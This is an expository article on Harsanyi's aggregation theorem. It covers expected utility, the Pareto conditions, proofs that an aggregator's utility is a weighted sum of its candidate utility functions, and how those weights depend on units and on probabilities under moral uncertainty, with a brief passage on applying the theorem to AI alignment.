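# Harsanyi's aggregation theorem for an agent with several candidate utility functions

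## Several candidate utility functions and what their agreement settles

Harsanyi's aggregation theorem is a result in decision theory and welfare economics about combining several rankings of risky options into one. The economist John Harsanyi published it in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955), as part of a case for utilitarianism. He was considering a society that must rank policies on behalf of its members, but the theorem holds for any agent that must take into account more than one utility function, which assigns a numerical score to each outcome. If such an agent maximizes expected utility and never contradicts a ranking on which all the functions agree, its own utility function must be a weighted sum of them.

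We call each function in the set a candidate utility function, or a candidate for short, and we call the agent that must form one ranking from all of them the aggregator. We say a candidate "prefers" one option to another when the first has higher expected utility under that function.

### Lotteries and expected utility

Each option is a lottery, a list of possible outcomes with a known probability for each, such as x with probability 0.5 and y with probability 0.5. An outcome that is certain counts as a lottery with one entry. Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, requires outcomes to be specific enough to determine everything that matters to anyone's well-being, since otherwise a single number could not score them.

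The expected utility of a lottery is the average of the utilities of its outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. If lottery p gives outcome o with probability p(o), and u(o) is the utility of that outcome, then

U(p) = Σ p(o) · u(o), summing over all outcomes o.

An agent maximizes expected utility if it ranks lotteries by this number.

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in the 1940s that utilities can be derived from preferences over lotteries, without introspection about how much anyone wants anything, provided the preferences obey four axioms. *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, 2025) sets these out in plain terms. Completeness means that, of any two lotteries, one is at least as good as the other. Transitivity means that if p is at least as good as q, and q is at least as good as r, then p is at least as good as r. Independence requires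 that if p is better than q, mixing the same chance of a third lottery into both does not change which is better. Continuity requires that if p is better than q and q is better than r, then some gamble between p and r is better than q and another is worse.

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk build a utility scale from bananas, strawberries and coconuts, but any three outcomes will do. If an agent likes x best, y least, and z somewhere in between, we can give x a utility of 10 and y a utility of 0. The utility of z then depends on which gamble between x and y the agent likes exactly as much as getting z for certain. If that gamble gives a 0.6 chance of x, z has utility 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6. If it gives a 0.9 chance of x, z has utility 9.

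The 10 and the 0 were arbitrary choices, so preferences determine a utility function only up to its zero point and its unit. Multiplying every utility by the same positive number and adding any constant doesn't change the ranking of lotteries, just as converting Celsius to Fahrenheit doesn't change which days are warmer. The utilities 10, 0 and 6 therefore carry the same information as 103, 3 and 63, and on every such scale z lies six tenths of the way from y to x. But if one function gives x a 10 and another gives y a 10, the preferences behind them don't establish that the two tens are equal in size.

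"Fix" has a restricted sense here, as Mongin and Pivato (2018) point out in *Social Evaluation under Risk and Uncertainty*. Other scores, such as the cubes of the expected utilities, would also put the lotteries in the right order, but a lottery's cubed score is no longer the average of its outcomes' scores. Only a change of zero and unit keeps the expected-utility form.

### Known chances and personal probabilities

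A lottery's description includes its probabilities, as a roulette wheel's does, but nobody tells a bettor the true chances in a horse race. Economists call the roulette case "risk" and the horse race "uncertainty", and Mongin and Pivato follow that usage although it clashes with ordinary English.

Leonard Savage's 1954 theory covers cases like the horse race, where options assign outcomes to states of the world without specifying probabilities. An agent whose preferences over these options satisfy Savage's axioms acts as if it had one personal probability function over the states and one utility function over the outcomes. It chooses as if to maximize subjective expected utility, which is the average utility of an option's outcomes, weighted by the agent's personal probabilities.

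Harsanyi's theorem assumes shared probabilities, so the candidate utility functions below are all paired with the same ones. This assumption fits a roulette table, where all agents use the same probabilities, but not a racetrack, where two coherent bettors can disagree. It matters because candidates paired with different beliefs cannot in general be averaged.

### An example with three outcomes

Suppose there are two candidates and three outcomes, with these utilities:

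| Option | Candidate 1 | Candidate 2 |
|---|---|---|
| x | 10 | 0 |
| y | 0 | 10 |
| z | 6 | 6 |
| Coin toss between x and y | 5 | 5 |

Candidate 1 ranks the outcomes x, z, y from best to worst, and candidate 2 ranks them y, z, x, so they disagree about every pair. They agree only when the options include lotteries. Both prefer z, with a utility of 6, to the coin toss, with an expected utility of 5.

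The candidates' agreement is also ex ante, meaning that it is judged before the uncertainty is resolved. Ex post, whichever way the coin has landed, one candidate assigns the outcome a utility of 10, which is more than it assigns to z.

The unanimity order contains only such agreements. It ranks one lottery above another only when at least one candidate assigns it higher utility and none assigns it lower. A gamble that gives x with probability r and y otherwise has utility 10r under candidate 1 and 10(1 − r) under candidate 2, so z ranks above it exactly when r is between 0.4 and 0.6, inclusive. At r = 0.7, the gamble's utilities are 7 and 3, and the unanimity order does not rank it against z because candidate 1 assigns the gamble higher utility while candidate 2 assigns it lower.

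The unanimity order leaves x and y unranked rather than tied. If they were tied, a slight improvement to x would make it preferred to y. But if x's utility rises to 10.1 for candidate 1 and 0.1 for candidate 2, candidate 2 still prefers y by a wide margin, so x is still not unanimously preferred. The unanimity order is transitive and satisfies independence, but it is incomplete.

An aggregator can establish where the candidates agree without a common scale, that is, without knowing how a unit of one utility function compares with a unit of another. Multiplying candidate 1's whole column by a hundred changes none of the verdicts above, because each verdict depends only on comparisons within each candidate's column.

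### The Pareto conditions

A Pareto condition requires the aggregator to follow the candidates where they agree. It has three main versions. Let p and q be any two lotteries.

- Pareto indifference: if every candidate is indifferent between p and q, so is the aggregator.
- Weak Pareto: if every candidate prefers p to q, so does the aggregator.
- Strong Pareto: if every candidate ranks p at least as high as q, so does the aggregator, and if at least one candidate also prefers p, the aggregator prefers p.

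Strong Pareto implies the other two. Some authors use its first half separately, and Pivato calls that half "semistrong Pareto" in *Weymark's Statement of Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem*. Following the unanimity order everywhere is the same as obeying the second half of strong Pareto.

The versions give different results in the example when z is compared with the gamble that has a 0.6 chance of x. Candidate 1 ranks them equally, at 6 each, and candidate 2 ranks z higher, at 6 against 4. Strong Pareto therefore requires the aggregator to prefer z, while weak Pareto places no constraint on this comparison because only candidate 2 ranks z higher. Pareto indifference places no constraint on lotteries over x, y and z, since no two different lotteries over them are ranked equally by both candidates. If a fourth outcome worth 5 to each candidate is added, Pareto indifference requires the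 aggregator to be indifferent between that outcome and the coin toss. According to Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, Harsanyi used Pareto indifference in 1955 and suggested a strong version in a footnote.

Harsanyi later called the theorem's philosophical assumptions "almost trivial" (quoted in Mongin 1994, *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem*), but they seem open to dispute. Suppose z were worth 4 to each candidate instead of 6. Both would then prefer the coin toss, and weak Pareto would require the aggregator to prefer it too, even though the toss is certain to leave one candidate with 10 and the other with 0, while z would give both 4. Greaves notes that anyone who thinks equality of well-being is valuable in itself has a principled reason to reject ex ante Pareto conditions like this one. One can accept that the aggregator should follow unanimous preferences between sure outcomes without accepting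 that it should follow unanimous preferences between gambles.

### People or hypotheses

The mathematics is the same whatever the candidate utility functions represent. In Harsanyi's setting, each function represents what one person prefers or, on the reading Greaves adopts, what is better for that person. The aggregator is a society or an impartial observer.

The set can also contain rival hypotheses about a single correct value function. *Uncertain Values* (Riedener 2021) describes a man with one pill, which can relieve either a woman's mild headache or a donkey's much greater pain. He knows what the pill will do, but is unsure whether a theory that puts human beings first is true, in which case it is better to treat the woman, or a theory that does not, which favors the donkey. At most one of these theories is right, and he has to act before he knows which.

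Riedener looks for a ranking of options that accounts for this sort of doubt and satisfies a Pareto condition across theories. Two options that are equally good on every theory with nonzero probability must rank equally. If one option is at least as good as another on all of these theories and better on some, it must rank higher. Riedener himself draws the parallel with Harsanyi. His formalism is more complex because the value of an outcome depends on which theory is true, but the structure of the argument is similar.

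The hypothesis reading involves two kinds of probability. One is the chance of each outcome in a lottery, such as how likely the pill is to work, and the other is the probability that each theory is correct. Only the first kind enters a candidate's expected utility. The second has no counterpart when the utility functions belong to different people, because a person is not a hypothesis that could be correct. The objection from equality is much weaker under this reading, since no one is worse off because a false theory scores an outcome at 0. A cautious agent might still dislike an option that one theory rates as terrible, but that is an attitude to risk, not a complaint about fairness.

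A designer of AI systems can face both readings at once. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the values and conduct that the company Anthropic intends for its Claude models. The model acts on behalf of its "principals", who are Anthropic, the operators who build products on the model, and the users who converse with it. These parties can want different things, and the document gives them different degrees of trust, which is the people reading. It also recommends "calibrated uncertainty across ethical and metaethical positions" and acting well under that uncertainty, which is close to the hypothesis reading. Neither passage tells the model to maximize a utility function, and the document generally favours judgment over fixed decision procedures. An expected-utility aggregator is one way to make these demands precise, but it is more rigid than the document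 asks for.

Other writers have applied the theorem to AI directly. The forum post *Harsanyi’s Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV* puts an AI meant to serve everyone in the place of Harsanyi's society, with one utility function per person. (CEV is coherent extrapolated volition, a proposal that an AI should act on what humanity would want if it knew and understood more.)

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) oppose aggregating preferences, which they regard as part of the dominant approach to making AI systems serve several people. They would instead have the affected parties negotiate standards for each system according to its role. They also deny that a rational agent must maximize expected utility. A reader who agrees can accept Harsanyi's proof without being bound by its conclusion, because the theorem applies only to an aggregator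 that obeys the axioms.

For an aggregator that does obey them, the unanimity order is not enough. It ranks z against the coin toss but not x against y, and completeness requires both rankings. Filling the gaps one pair at a time can contradict the unanimity order. Suppose the aggregator scores x at 10, y at 8 and z at 7. Its ranking of each pair of outcomes matches that of one candidate or the other, but the coin toss scores 9, above z, even though both candidates prefer z. The candidates' agreement about lotteries therefore limits how the aggregator may score the outcomes, even though they disagree about every pair of outcomes. What must a complete expected-utility ranking look like if it never contradicts the unanimity order?

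## The theorem and its proof

Such a ranking must come from a weighted sum of the candidate utility functions, plus a constant that doesn't affect the order. The possible weights depend on which Pareto condition the aggregator obeys. Weymark (1991) worked through the variants in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi–Sen debate on utilitarianism*, and Pivato condensed them into one theorem.

Let u₁, …, uₘ be the candidate utility functions and U the aggregator's. We write uᵢ(p) and U(p) for the expected utility of lottery p under uᵢ and U.

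- Under Pareto indifference, there are weights a₁, …, aₘ and a constant b such that U = a₁u₁ + … + aₘuₘ + b. Some of the weights may be negative.
- Under semistrong Pareto, the first half of strong Pareto, there are such weights with none below zero.
- Under strong Pareto, there are such weights with all of them above zero.

Weak Pareto needs an extra assumption, discussed below. If all the candidates are the same function u, strong Pareto requires the aggregator to use u too, up to the choice of zero and unit. *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk* (2026) points out that some rules for aggregators with incomplete rankings lack this property.

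### Why shared indifference forces a sum

Suppose there are n outcomes. A utility function is then a list of n numbers, one per outcome, and a lottery is a list of n probabilities. The expected utility of the lottery is the dot product of the two lists, which is the sum of their entry-by-entry products. *Harsányi's Utilitarian Theorem* (Hänni 2023) uses this to give a short proof. It shows that if U is not a sum of the required form, there are two lotteries that have equal expected utility under every candidate but not under U.

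The lists of the form a₁u₁ + … + aₘuₘ + b(1, …, 1), for any weights aᵢ and any constant b, make up a subspace, such as a line or a plane through the origin. If U lies outside this subspace, let w be U minus the foot of the perpendicular from U to the subspace. Then w is at right angles to everything in the subspace, so its dot product with each uᵢ and with (1, …, 1) is zero. Its dot product with U is |w|², the squared length of w, which is positive.

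The entries of w therefore add up to zero, so w describes a way of moving probability between outcomes without changing the total. Start from the lottery μ that gives every outcome probability 1/n, and let ν = μ + εw, with ε small enough to keep every probability positive. Then

uᵢ(ν) = uᵢ(μ) for every candidate, but U(ν) = U(μ) + ε|w|².

Every candidate utility function gives μ and ν the same expected utility, but U gives ν a higher one. This contradicts Pareto indifference, so U must lie in the subspace.

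We can apply the construction to the earlier example by including the fourth outcome, worth 5 to each candidate, which we now call t. In the order x, y, z, t, the candidates' utilities are (10, 0, 6, 5) and (0, 10, 6, 5). Suppose the aggregator scores each outcome by the lower of the two utilities, so U = (0, 0, 6, 5), and maximizes the expected score. Then w = (−5/3, −5/3, 0, 10/3), which moves probability from x and y to t. With ε = 0.06, the uniform lottery becomes (0.15, 0.15, 0.25, 0.45). Each candidate's expected utility stays at 5.25, but the aggregator's rises from 2.75 to 3.75. The aggregator violates Pareto indifference, even though it maximizes expected utility, because it gives unequal outcomes a low score.

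Without t, the construction cannot be carried out, because the lists (10, 0, 6), (0, 10, 6) and (1, 1, 1) span three-dimensional space and every possible U is therefore a combination of them. Only the signs of the weights then distinguish an acceptable aggregator from an unacceptable one.

### The signs of the weights

Hänni gets the signs of the weights by separating a point from a cone, and Farkas's lemma uses the same idea. According to the lemma, for any finite collection of lists and any further list U, exactly one of two things is true. Either U is a sum of lists in the collection with non-negative multipliers, or there is a list v whose dot product is non-negative with every list in the collection and negative with U. Geometrically, the non-negative sums form a cone with its tip at the origin, and if U is outside the cone, a plane separates the two.

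Let the collection consist of u₁, …, uₘ together with (1, …, 1) and (−1, …, −1), so that the constant can have either sign. If U is not a non-negative weighted sum of these vectors, the lemma gives a vector v. Its dot products with (1, …, 1) and (−1, …, −1) are both at least zero, so its entries sum to zero and v is again a shift of probability. Adding a small positive multiple of v to the uniform lottery gives a lottery with at least as much expected utility under every candidate, but less under U. This violates semistrong Pareto, so non-negative weights exist.

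Under strong Pareto, we can apply the lemma again to show that U has an expression in which every weight is positive. For any candidate i, we add −U to the collection. If −uᵢ were not a non-negative sum of the enlarged collection, the lemma would give a shift of probability that raises the expected value of uᵢ without lowering that of any other candidate or raising that of U, contrary to strong Pareto. So −uᵢ is such a sum, and rearranging the equation gives an expression for U in which candidate i's weight is positive and no weight is negative. (If −U has multiplier zero, the rearrangement instead gives a weighted sum of the candidates that equals a constant, and we can add this sum to the expression for U that we already have.) Averaging the expressions obtained for each candidate gives one in which every weight is positive.

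Coulhon and Mongin (1989), in *Social Choice Theory in the Case of Von Neumann-Morgenstern Utilities*, rejected Harsanyi's suggestion that strong Pareto makes the weights positive. They maintained that when some candidate utility functions are combinations of others, every possible set of weights may include one that is zero or negative. The argument above rules that out, as does the more general theorem in De Meyer and Mongin (1995), *A note on affine aggregation*. In such cases, U can still be written with many different sets of weights, not all of them positive. For instance, if u₂ = 2u₁ and U = 3u₁, then U equals both u₁ + u₂ and 5u₁ − u₂.

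Weak Pareto does not guarantee that the aggregator's utility function is a weighted sum of the candidates'. It constrains the aggregator only when all candidates strictly prefer the same one of two lotteries, which may never happen. If u₂ = −u₁, the two candidates' strict preferences are always opposed, so weak Pareto places no constraint on the aggregator. Nascimento (2026), in *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation*, repeats an example of Weymark's with three outcomes. Candidate 1 assigns them utilities 1, 0, 0 and candidate 2 assigns them 0, 1, 1, which gives the same ranking as −u₁. The aggregator assigns them 0, 0, 1. This satisfies weak Pareto, but the aggregator prefers the third outcome to the second although both candidates are indifferent, so its utility function is not a weighted sum of theirs.

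A single constant candidate can cause the same problem. De Meyer and Mongin consider u₁ = −U alongside a constant u₂. Pareto indifference holds, and weak Pareto holds too, because u₂ never ranks one option strictly above another. But U reverses u₁'s ranking, giving u₁ a weight of −1.

De Meyer and Mongin's remedy is to assume minimum agreement, which means there is at least one pair of lotteries, p* and q*, such that every candidate prefers p* to q*. Weak Pareto then implies semistrong Pareto. To see why, suppose every candidate ranks p at least as high as q, but the aggregator prefers q. If we mix a small chance of p* into p and the same chance of q* into q, every candidate strictly prefers the first mixture. If that chance is small enough, the aggregator still prefers the second, which violates weak Pareto. So the weights can't be negative. They can't all be zero either, because the aggregator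 would then be indifferent between p* and q*, which also violates weak Pareto. The running example meets the condition, because both candidates prefer z to the coin toss.

These arguments also apply when the candidates represent states of the world rather than people or theories. De Meyer and Mongin include this case, in which each candidate assigns an option the utility of what the option yields in one state. The Pareto condition then becomes the rule that an option at least as good in every state is at least as good overall. The weights, scaled to add up to 1, are the agent's personal probabilities for the states.

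### The example with signs

Take the original three outcomes, and suppose the aggregator scores x, y and z at 1, 1 and 0.9. It prefers the coin toss between x and y, which it scores at 1, to z, against both candidates. To find its weights we solve

10a₁ + b = 1, 10a₂ + b = 1, 6a₁ + 6a₂ + b = 0.9.

The only solution is a₁ = a₂ = −0.05 and b = 1.5. The aggregator is an exact weighted sum of the candidates, as Pareto indifference requires, but it gives each of them a negative weight.

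The aggregator at the end of the previous section, with scores of 10, 8 and 7, is less obviously perverse, but its weights are −0.9 and −1.1, with a constant of 19. Both weights are negative, so raising either candidate utility while holding the other fixed lowers the aggregator's score. One would not have guessed this from its ranking of sure outcomes alone.

In this example we can read the sign of each weight off a single comparison. Solving the equations for general scores gives

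a₁ = ½[U(z) − 0.4U(x) − 0.6U(y)] and a₂ = ½[U(z) − 0.6U(x) − 0.4U(y)].

The expression for a₁ compares z with a gamble that has a 0.4 chance of x and otherwise gives y. Candidate 2 is indifferent between them, since both have a utility of 6, while candidate 1 prefers z, with a utility of 6 compared with 4 for the gamble. So candidate 1's weight is positive exactly when the aggregator also prefers z to the gamble. The expression for a₂ makes the same comparison with the candidates' roles reversed. The gambles in these two comparisons are the endpoints of the range that the unanimity order ranks below z. Everything strong Pareto requires of an aggregator in this example follows from the two comparisons.

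That still allows different rankings. Equal weights of 1 give x, y and z scores of 10, 10 and 12, so z comes first. Weights of 2 and 1 give scores of 20, 10 and 18, so x comes first. With positive weights, z cannot come last, because it must rank above a gamble between the other two outcomes.

### One ranking, or one choice at a time

Harsanyi's theorem concerns an aggregator that ranks every lottery. A similar result, easily confused with it, concerns an agent that only has to choose one of the options available to it.

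Each option can be represented as a point whose coordinates are its utilities under the two candidates. An option is Pareto-optimal if no other available option has at least as much utility under both candidates and more under one. If the agent can randomize between options, the available points form a convex set, which contains the line segment between any two of its points. Every Pareto-optimal point in a convex set maximizes some weighted sum of the utilities, with no negative weights and at least one positive weight.

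The proof is mostly geometric. The points that score higher than s on both candidate utility functions fill a quadrant with its corner at s, and since s is Pareto-optimal, none of them is available. The quadrant and the available set are both convex and don't overlap, so some line through s separates them. That line can't cut into the quadrant, so it must be horizontal, vertical or downward-sloping, and we can write it as a₁u₁ + a₂u₂ = c with neither coefficient negative. No available point lies beyond the line, so none has a higher weighted sum than s. With more than two candidates, a plane or its higher-dimensional counterpart replaces the line.

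This result depends on the agent being able to randomize. Suppose the options are (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4), and the agent must choose one outright. The option (4, 4) is Pareto-optimal, since moving to either alternative would lower one candidate's utility by 4. But no weighted sum is maximized there, because (4, 4) scores 4(a₁ + a₂), while the better of the other two scores at least their average, 5(a₁ + a₂). If the agent can toss a fair coin between the first two options, it can get (5, 5) in expectation, which is higher for both candidates, so (4, 4) is no longer Pareto-optimal. An agent that can't or won't randomize may therefore have reasonable choices that don't maximize any weighted sum.

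An option that maximizes a weighted sum is sure to be Pareto-optimal if all the weights are positive. If one weight is zero, the option is only sure to be weakly optimal, meaning that no alternative is better for every candidate. With weights of 1 and 0, for example, the options (10, 0) and (10, 3) both score 10, so the agent might choose (10, 0) even though (10, 3) is better for candidate 2 and equally good for candidate 1.

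We can't always avoid the problem by requiring positive weights. Nascimento uses a quarter-disc to illustrate a similar difficulty. Suppose the available points are those with non-negative coordinates that lie within distance 1 of the origin. The point (1, 0) is Pareto-optimal, but any positive weight on candidate 2 moves the maximum further round the arc. Near (1, 0), moving along the arc raises candidate 2's utility by much more than it lowers candidate 1's, and the ratio of gain to loss has no upper limit. Optimization theorists call a point "properly efficient" if this ratio is bounded, so (1, 0) is not properly efficient. If the available set instead consists of mixtures of finitely many options, its boundary is made of flat faces, so every Pareto-optimal point maximizes a sum with positive weights.

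A bigger difference from Harsanyi's theorem is that the weights may change with the set of options. Two standard bargaining rules illustrate this. The Nash rule picks the option with the largest product of the parties' gains over what they would get without an agreement, while the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule gives each party the same fraction of its largest possible gain. Peitler and Schlag (2024) point out in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* that neither rule amounts to choosing the best option under a single expected-utility ranking.

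A small example shows the conflict. Suppose failure to agree is worth 0 to both candidates. One menu contains x, at (10, 0), y, at (0, 10), and every gamble between them. Both rules choose the coin toss, at (5, 5). A second menu contains x, a new outcome s at (0, 5), and every gamble between those two. Both rules again choose the coin toss, which is now worth (5, 2.5). An expected-utility ranking that produced both choices would have to be indifferent between x and y, because otherwise the better of the two would beat the toss. It would also have to be indifferent between x and s, for the same reason, and therefore between y and s. But strong Pareto requires the aggregator to prefer y to s, because candidate 2 prefers y, 10 to 5, and candidate 1 is indifferent.

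Each choice does maximize a weighted sum within its own menu, as the supporting line guarantees. The weights are equal in the menu with y, but candidate 2's weight is twice candidate 1's in the menu with s. Peitler and Schlag accept weights that depend on the menu in one of their proposals, which rescales each candidate's utilities to run from 0 to 1 within the menu and then adds them.

So an agent can make a Pareto-optimal choice from every menu without maximizing a fixed weighted sum. But shifting the weights between menus can lower one expected utility without raising the other. If the two menus are equally likely to come up, tossing the coin each time gives expected utilities of 5 and 3.75, while choosing y from the menu that offers it and x from the other gives 5 and 5. Hänni mentions that a probability distribution over future decisions allows a stricter Pareto condition, which treats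 whole policies as the options.

### The gap in Harsanyi's proof

Harsanyi's own proof was not quite sound. According to d'Aspremont and Mongin's *A Welfarist Version of Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem*, it relied on an unstated condition that later writers call independent prospects. For each candidate utility function, there must be two lotteries that have different expected utilities under that function but equal expected utilities under each of the others.

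The condition is convenient because we can then vary one candidate's utility at a time. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, who favour intuition over generality, argue this way about dividing fruit between Ann and Bob. They work out the moral value of giving Ann an apple while Bob gets his least favourite fruit, do the same for Bob and a strawberry, and then combine the two with a coin toss. The argument is easy to follow, but it requires outcomes that affect one person and leave the other's utility unchanged. If two candidates have the same utility function, or exactly opposed ones, no lottery can change one's utility without changing the other's. The theorem still holds in those cases, but a proof that relies on the condition doesn't cover them.

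Coulhon and Mongin found the 1955 argument indefinite and identified a mistake in the version Harsanyi published in 1977. There he treats the aggregator's utility as a function of the candidates' utilities, and in one step he multiplies those utilities by a negative number. That step works only if the origin is first moved to a point inside the set of attainable utilities, and Harsanyi did not move it. Michael Resnik had noticed in 1983 that Harsanyi seemed to assume an alternative with special properties, and he offered a supposed counterexample to the theorem. Coulhon and Mongin reply that everything Harsanyi appeared to assume follows from ordinary facts about convex sets.

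Later work repaired the proof. Zoltan Domotor in 1979 and Kim Border in an unpublished note of 1981 showed that the independent prospects assumption was unnecessary. Peter Fishburn gave a long inductive proof in 1984, in a very general setting. Border's published note, *More on Harsanyi's utilitarian cardinal welfare theorem* (1985), replaced these arguments with a separation argument, the same basic tool used to prove Farkas's lemma.

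Coulhon and Mongin's proof doesn't require finitely many outcomes. By Pareto indifference, two lotteries with the same list of candidate utilities must have the same value of U, so U(p) = F(u₁(p), …, uₘ(p)) for some function F. Mixing two lotteries mixes their lists and their U-values in the same proportion, because u₁, …, uₘ and U are all expected utility functions. F therefore preserves mixtures. The attainable lists form a convex set, and any function that preserves mixtures on such a set has the form a₁r₁ + … + aₘrₘ + b, where r₁, …, rₘ are the entries of the list.

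This version shows more clearly where the additive form comes from. Pareto indifference only ensures that the aggregator's preferences depend only on the candidates' utilities, which would still allow F to be a product or a minimum. F must be a sum because the aggregator also maximizes expected utility.

### Infinitely many candidates

An agent that is unsure what is valuable may have a continuum of candidate utility functions, one for each possible value of some parameter. If the number of outcomes is a finite number n, the result for Pareto indifference still holds. Each utility function is a list of n numbers, so some set of at most n − 1 candidates, together with the constant list, spans everything the infinite set does.

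The signs of the weights are harder to settle, because the cone of non-negative sums may lack part of its boundary. Suppose there are three outcomes and a candidate for each positive whole number k, with utilities (1, 1/k, 0), and the aggregator's utilities are (1, 0, 0). This aggregator obeys semistrong Pareto. If every candidate ranks p at least as high as q, then p must give the first outcome at least as much probability as q does, because 1/k approaches 0 as k grows. But (1, 0, 0) is not a non-negative sum of the candidates, since every candidate puts the second outcome above the third, and so does any sum with a positive weight. It is a limit of such sums, which is all that semistrong Pareto guarantees for an infinite set. The aggregator also violates weak Pareto, because it is indifferent between the second and third outcomes while every candidate strictly prefers the second.

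The limits cause no trouble if the set of candidates is compact, which for lists of numbers means that it is bounded and contains its own limits, and if there is some pair of lotteries on which all the candidates strictly agree. The weights then form a measure μ, which assigns weight to ranges of candidates as well as to single ones, and an integral replaces the sum:

U(p) = ∫ u_θ(p) dμ(θ), where θ labels the candidates.

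This also works with infinitely many outcomes, provided each lottery's utility varies continuously with θ. Riedener's pill is a simple case. Suppose relieving the woman's headache is worth 1, relieving the donkey is worth 5θ and doing nothing is worth 0, where θ ranges from 0 to 1 and represents how much a donkey's pain counts. Spreading the weight evenly over θ gives the donkey's relief a score of 2.5. Putting all the weight on θ = 0.5 gives the same scores, so we can't tell from the ranking which weighting produced it.

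*Aggregation for potentially infinite populations without continuity or completeness* (2019) treats infinitely many people in a more abstract setting. A linear map still combines their utilities, but it need not be a sum over individuals. In general only "finite additivity" holds, though the paper identifies cases in which full additivity returns. The aggregator with utilities (1, 0, 0) above shows how a linear rule can fail to be a sum. It takes the limit of the candidates' utilities, so no single candidate carries any weight, and deleting the first million would not change the result.

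### When the aggregator is only roughly Paretian

Nascimento shows that small violations of unanimity cannot make U wildly different from a weighted sum. Otherwise the theorem would be of little practical interest, because we can't expect a real agent or committee to respect unanimity every time.

He relaxes semistrong Pareto by a tolerance ε. Whenever every candidate ranks p at least as high as q, the aggregator may still prefer q, but by no more than ε on its own utility scale:

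U(p) ≥ U(q) − ε.

An aggregator satisfies this condition exactly when some weighted sum of the candidates, with no negative weights, lies within ε/2 of U at every lottery. He also proves that in many standard settings, including any with finitely many outcomes, the distance from U to the nearest such sum is exactly half the size of the aggregator's worst violation.

We can check this with the aggregator that scores x, y and z at 10, 8 and 7. Its largest violation is to prefer a gamble with a 0.6 chance of x and a 0.4 chance of y, which it scores at 9.2, to z, which it scores at 7. Candidate 1 is indifferent between the two and candidate 2 prefers z. The violation is 2.2, so the nearest sum should be half that distance away, at 1.1. The function 0.2u₁ + 6.9 is at this distance, since it scores the outcomes at 8.9, 6.9 and 8.1, each 1.1 from the aggregator's score.

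This is a large violation, and the nearest sum gives candidate 2 zero weight. The aggregator with scores of 1, 1 and 0.9 does worse. Its violation is only 0.1, but that is the full range of its utility function, and its best approximation is the constant 0.95, which gives both candidates zero weight. The bound is informative only when ε is small compared with the difference between the aggregator's best and worst options.

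Rescaling a candidate's utility function changes nothing of substance, because its weight can be adjusted to compensate. But the scale of U now matters, because ε is in units of U, and measuring an aggregator's faults requires fixing those units first. Nascimento suggests choosing two reference options and expressing the tolerance as a fraction of the utility difference between them.

One could instead apply the tolerance to the candidates' preferences, requiring the aggregator to follow them only when each candidate i prefers p by at least some threshold εᵢ. This might suit an aggregator that can't measure the candidates' utilities precisely. With finitely many outcomes, Nascimento finds that U is again a non-negative weighted sum plus an error that varies by at most a₁ε₁ + … + aₘεₘ from one lottery to another. The bound now depends on the weights, so nobody can tell how large the error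 may be without first comparing the candidates' units.

Tolerance also makes a zero weight hard to distinguish from a small positive one. Nascimento adapts another of Weymark's examples, in which the aggregator adopts candidate 1's utility function and disregards candidate 2 even where candidate 1 is indifferent. This aggregator fails strong Pareto but satisfies the approximate version for every positive ε, because giving candidate 2 a weight of ε or less would change the aggregator's scores too little to matter.

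## Where the weights come from and what they mean

Harsanyi's theorem guarantees that weights exist, but it does not give their values. If we already know an aggregator's ranking, we can solve for its weights, as we did for the one that scored x, y and z at 10, 8 and 7. An agent that is still forming its ranking can't do this, so it must choose the weights on some other basis.

### Units and uniqueness

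A weight has meaning only relative to the unit of the utility function it multiplies. Suppose the aggregator uses U = u₁ + u₂. If we double candidate 1's utilities, the aggregator must halve candidate 1's weight to keep the same ranking. As Gustafsson and Kowalczyk point out, we can always choose units that have the weights built in, which turns the weighted sum into a plain sum. So the claim that the aggregator weights its candidates equally has no meaning until we fix the units.

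Sometimes the scale of a utility function carries information. *Rational Bargaining* (2026) gives an example in which two agents bargain over an indivisible item worth $100 to one and $50 to the other. If the utilities are sums of money the agents would pay, there is a reason to give the item to the first agent. If they only represent preferences over lotteries, halving the first agent's utilities removes that reason without changing any preference.

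Caradonna and Raines (2026), in *Interpersonally Comparable Utility*, generalize the role that money plays here. In their simplest case, t extra units of some commodity add exactly t to everyone's utility, so a utility difference of t means the same thing for each person. They call a set of utility functions comparable when a common unit of this kind exists, though the "commodity" may be an abstract way of transforming one social state into another. The same preferences can have several common units, which generally lead to different social rankings, and the preferences alone don't determine which unit to use. For example, Harsanyi's sum and the Nash welfare function are both sums of comparable utilities, measured in different units. The Nash function multiplies people's gains, which is equivalent to adding their logarithms.

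Even with every unit fixed, a ranking may not determine the weights, as we saw when u₂ was twice u₁. *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem* (Fleurbaey and Mongin, 2015) states that the weights are unique exactly when the candidates are affinely independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others plus a constant. The two candidates in the running example are affinely independent. If we add a third, u₃ = u₁ + u₂, it scores x, y and z at 10, 10 and 12. An aggregator that scores them at 20, 20 and 24 could then have weights of (1, 1, 1), (2, 2, 0), (0, 0, 2) or even (3, 3, −1). If the candidates are people, we can't tell from its ranking whether it counts all three, ignores the third, or counts only the third.

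### Probability times scale

If the candidates are rival hypotheses about what is valuable, there is an obvious source of weights, which is how likely each hypothesis is to be correct. But probabilities are only half of what we need. Let pᵢ be the probability of hypothesis i, and let kᵢ be the number that converts its unit into a common unit. The expected value of an option is then the sum of the terms pᵢkᵢuᵢ, so

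aᵢ = pᵢkᵢ.

If the two candidates are equally probable and their units count equally, x, y and z in the running example score 5, 5 and 6, and the agent chooses z. If one unit of candidate 1 is worth two of candidate 2, the scores become 10, 5 and 9, and the agent chooses x. More evidence about which hypothesis is correct wouldn't show which calculation to use, because both use the same probabilities. Weights in the ratio 2 to 1 could reflect even odds and a doubled unit, or odds of 2 to 1 and equal units.

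Many philosophers doubt that such conversion factors exist. Riedener quotes Edward Gracely's view that comparisons of value between theories are "essentially meaningless". In the pill case, it is hard to see what could make a unit of value on the theory that puts humans first equal to a unit on the theory that does not.

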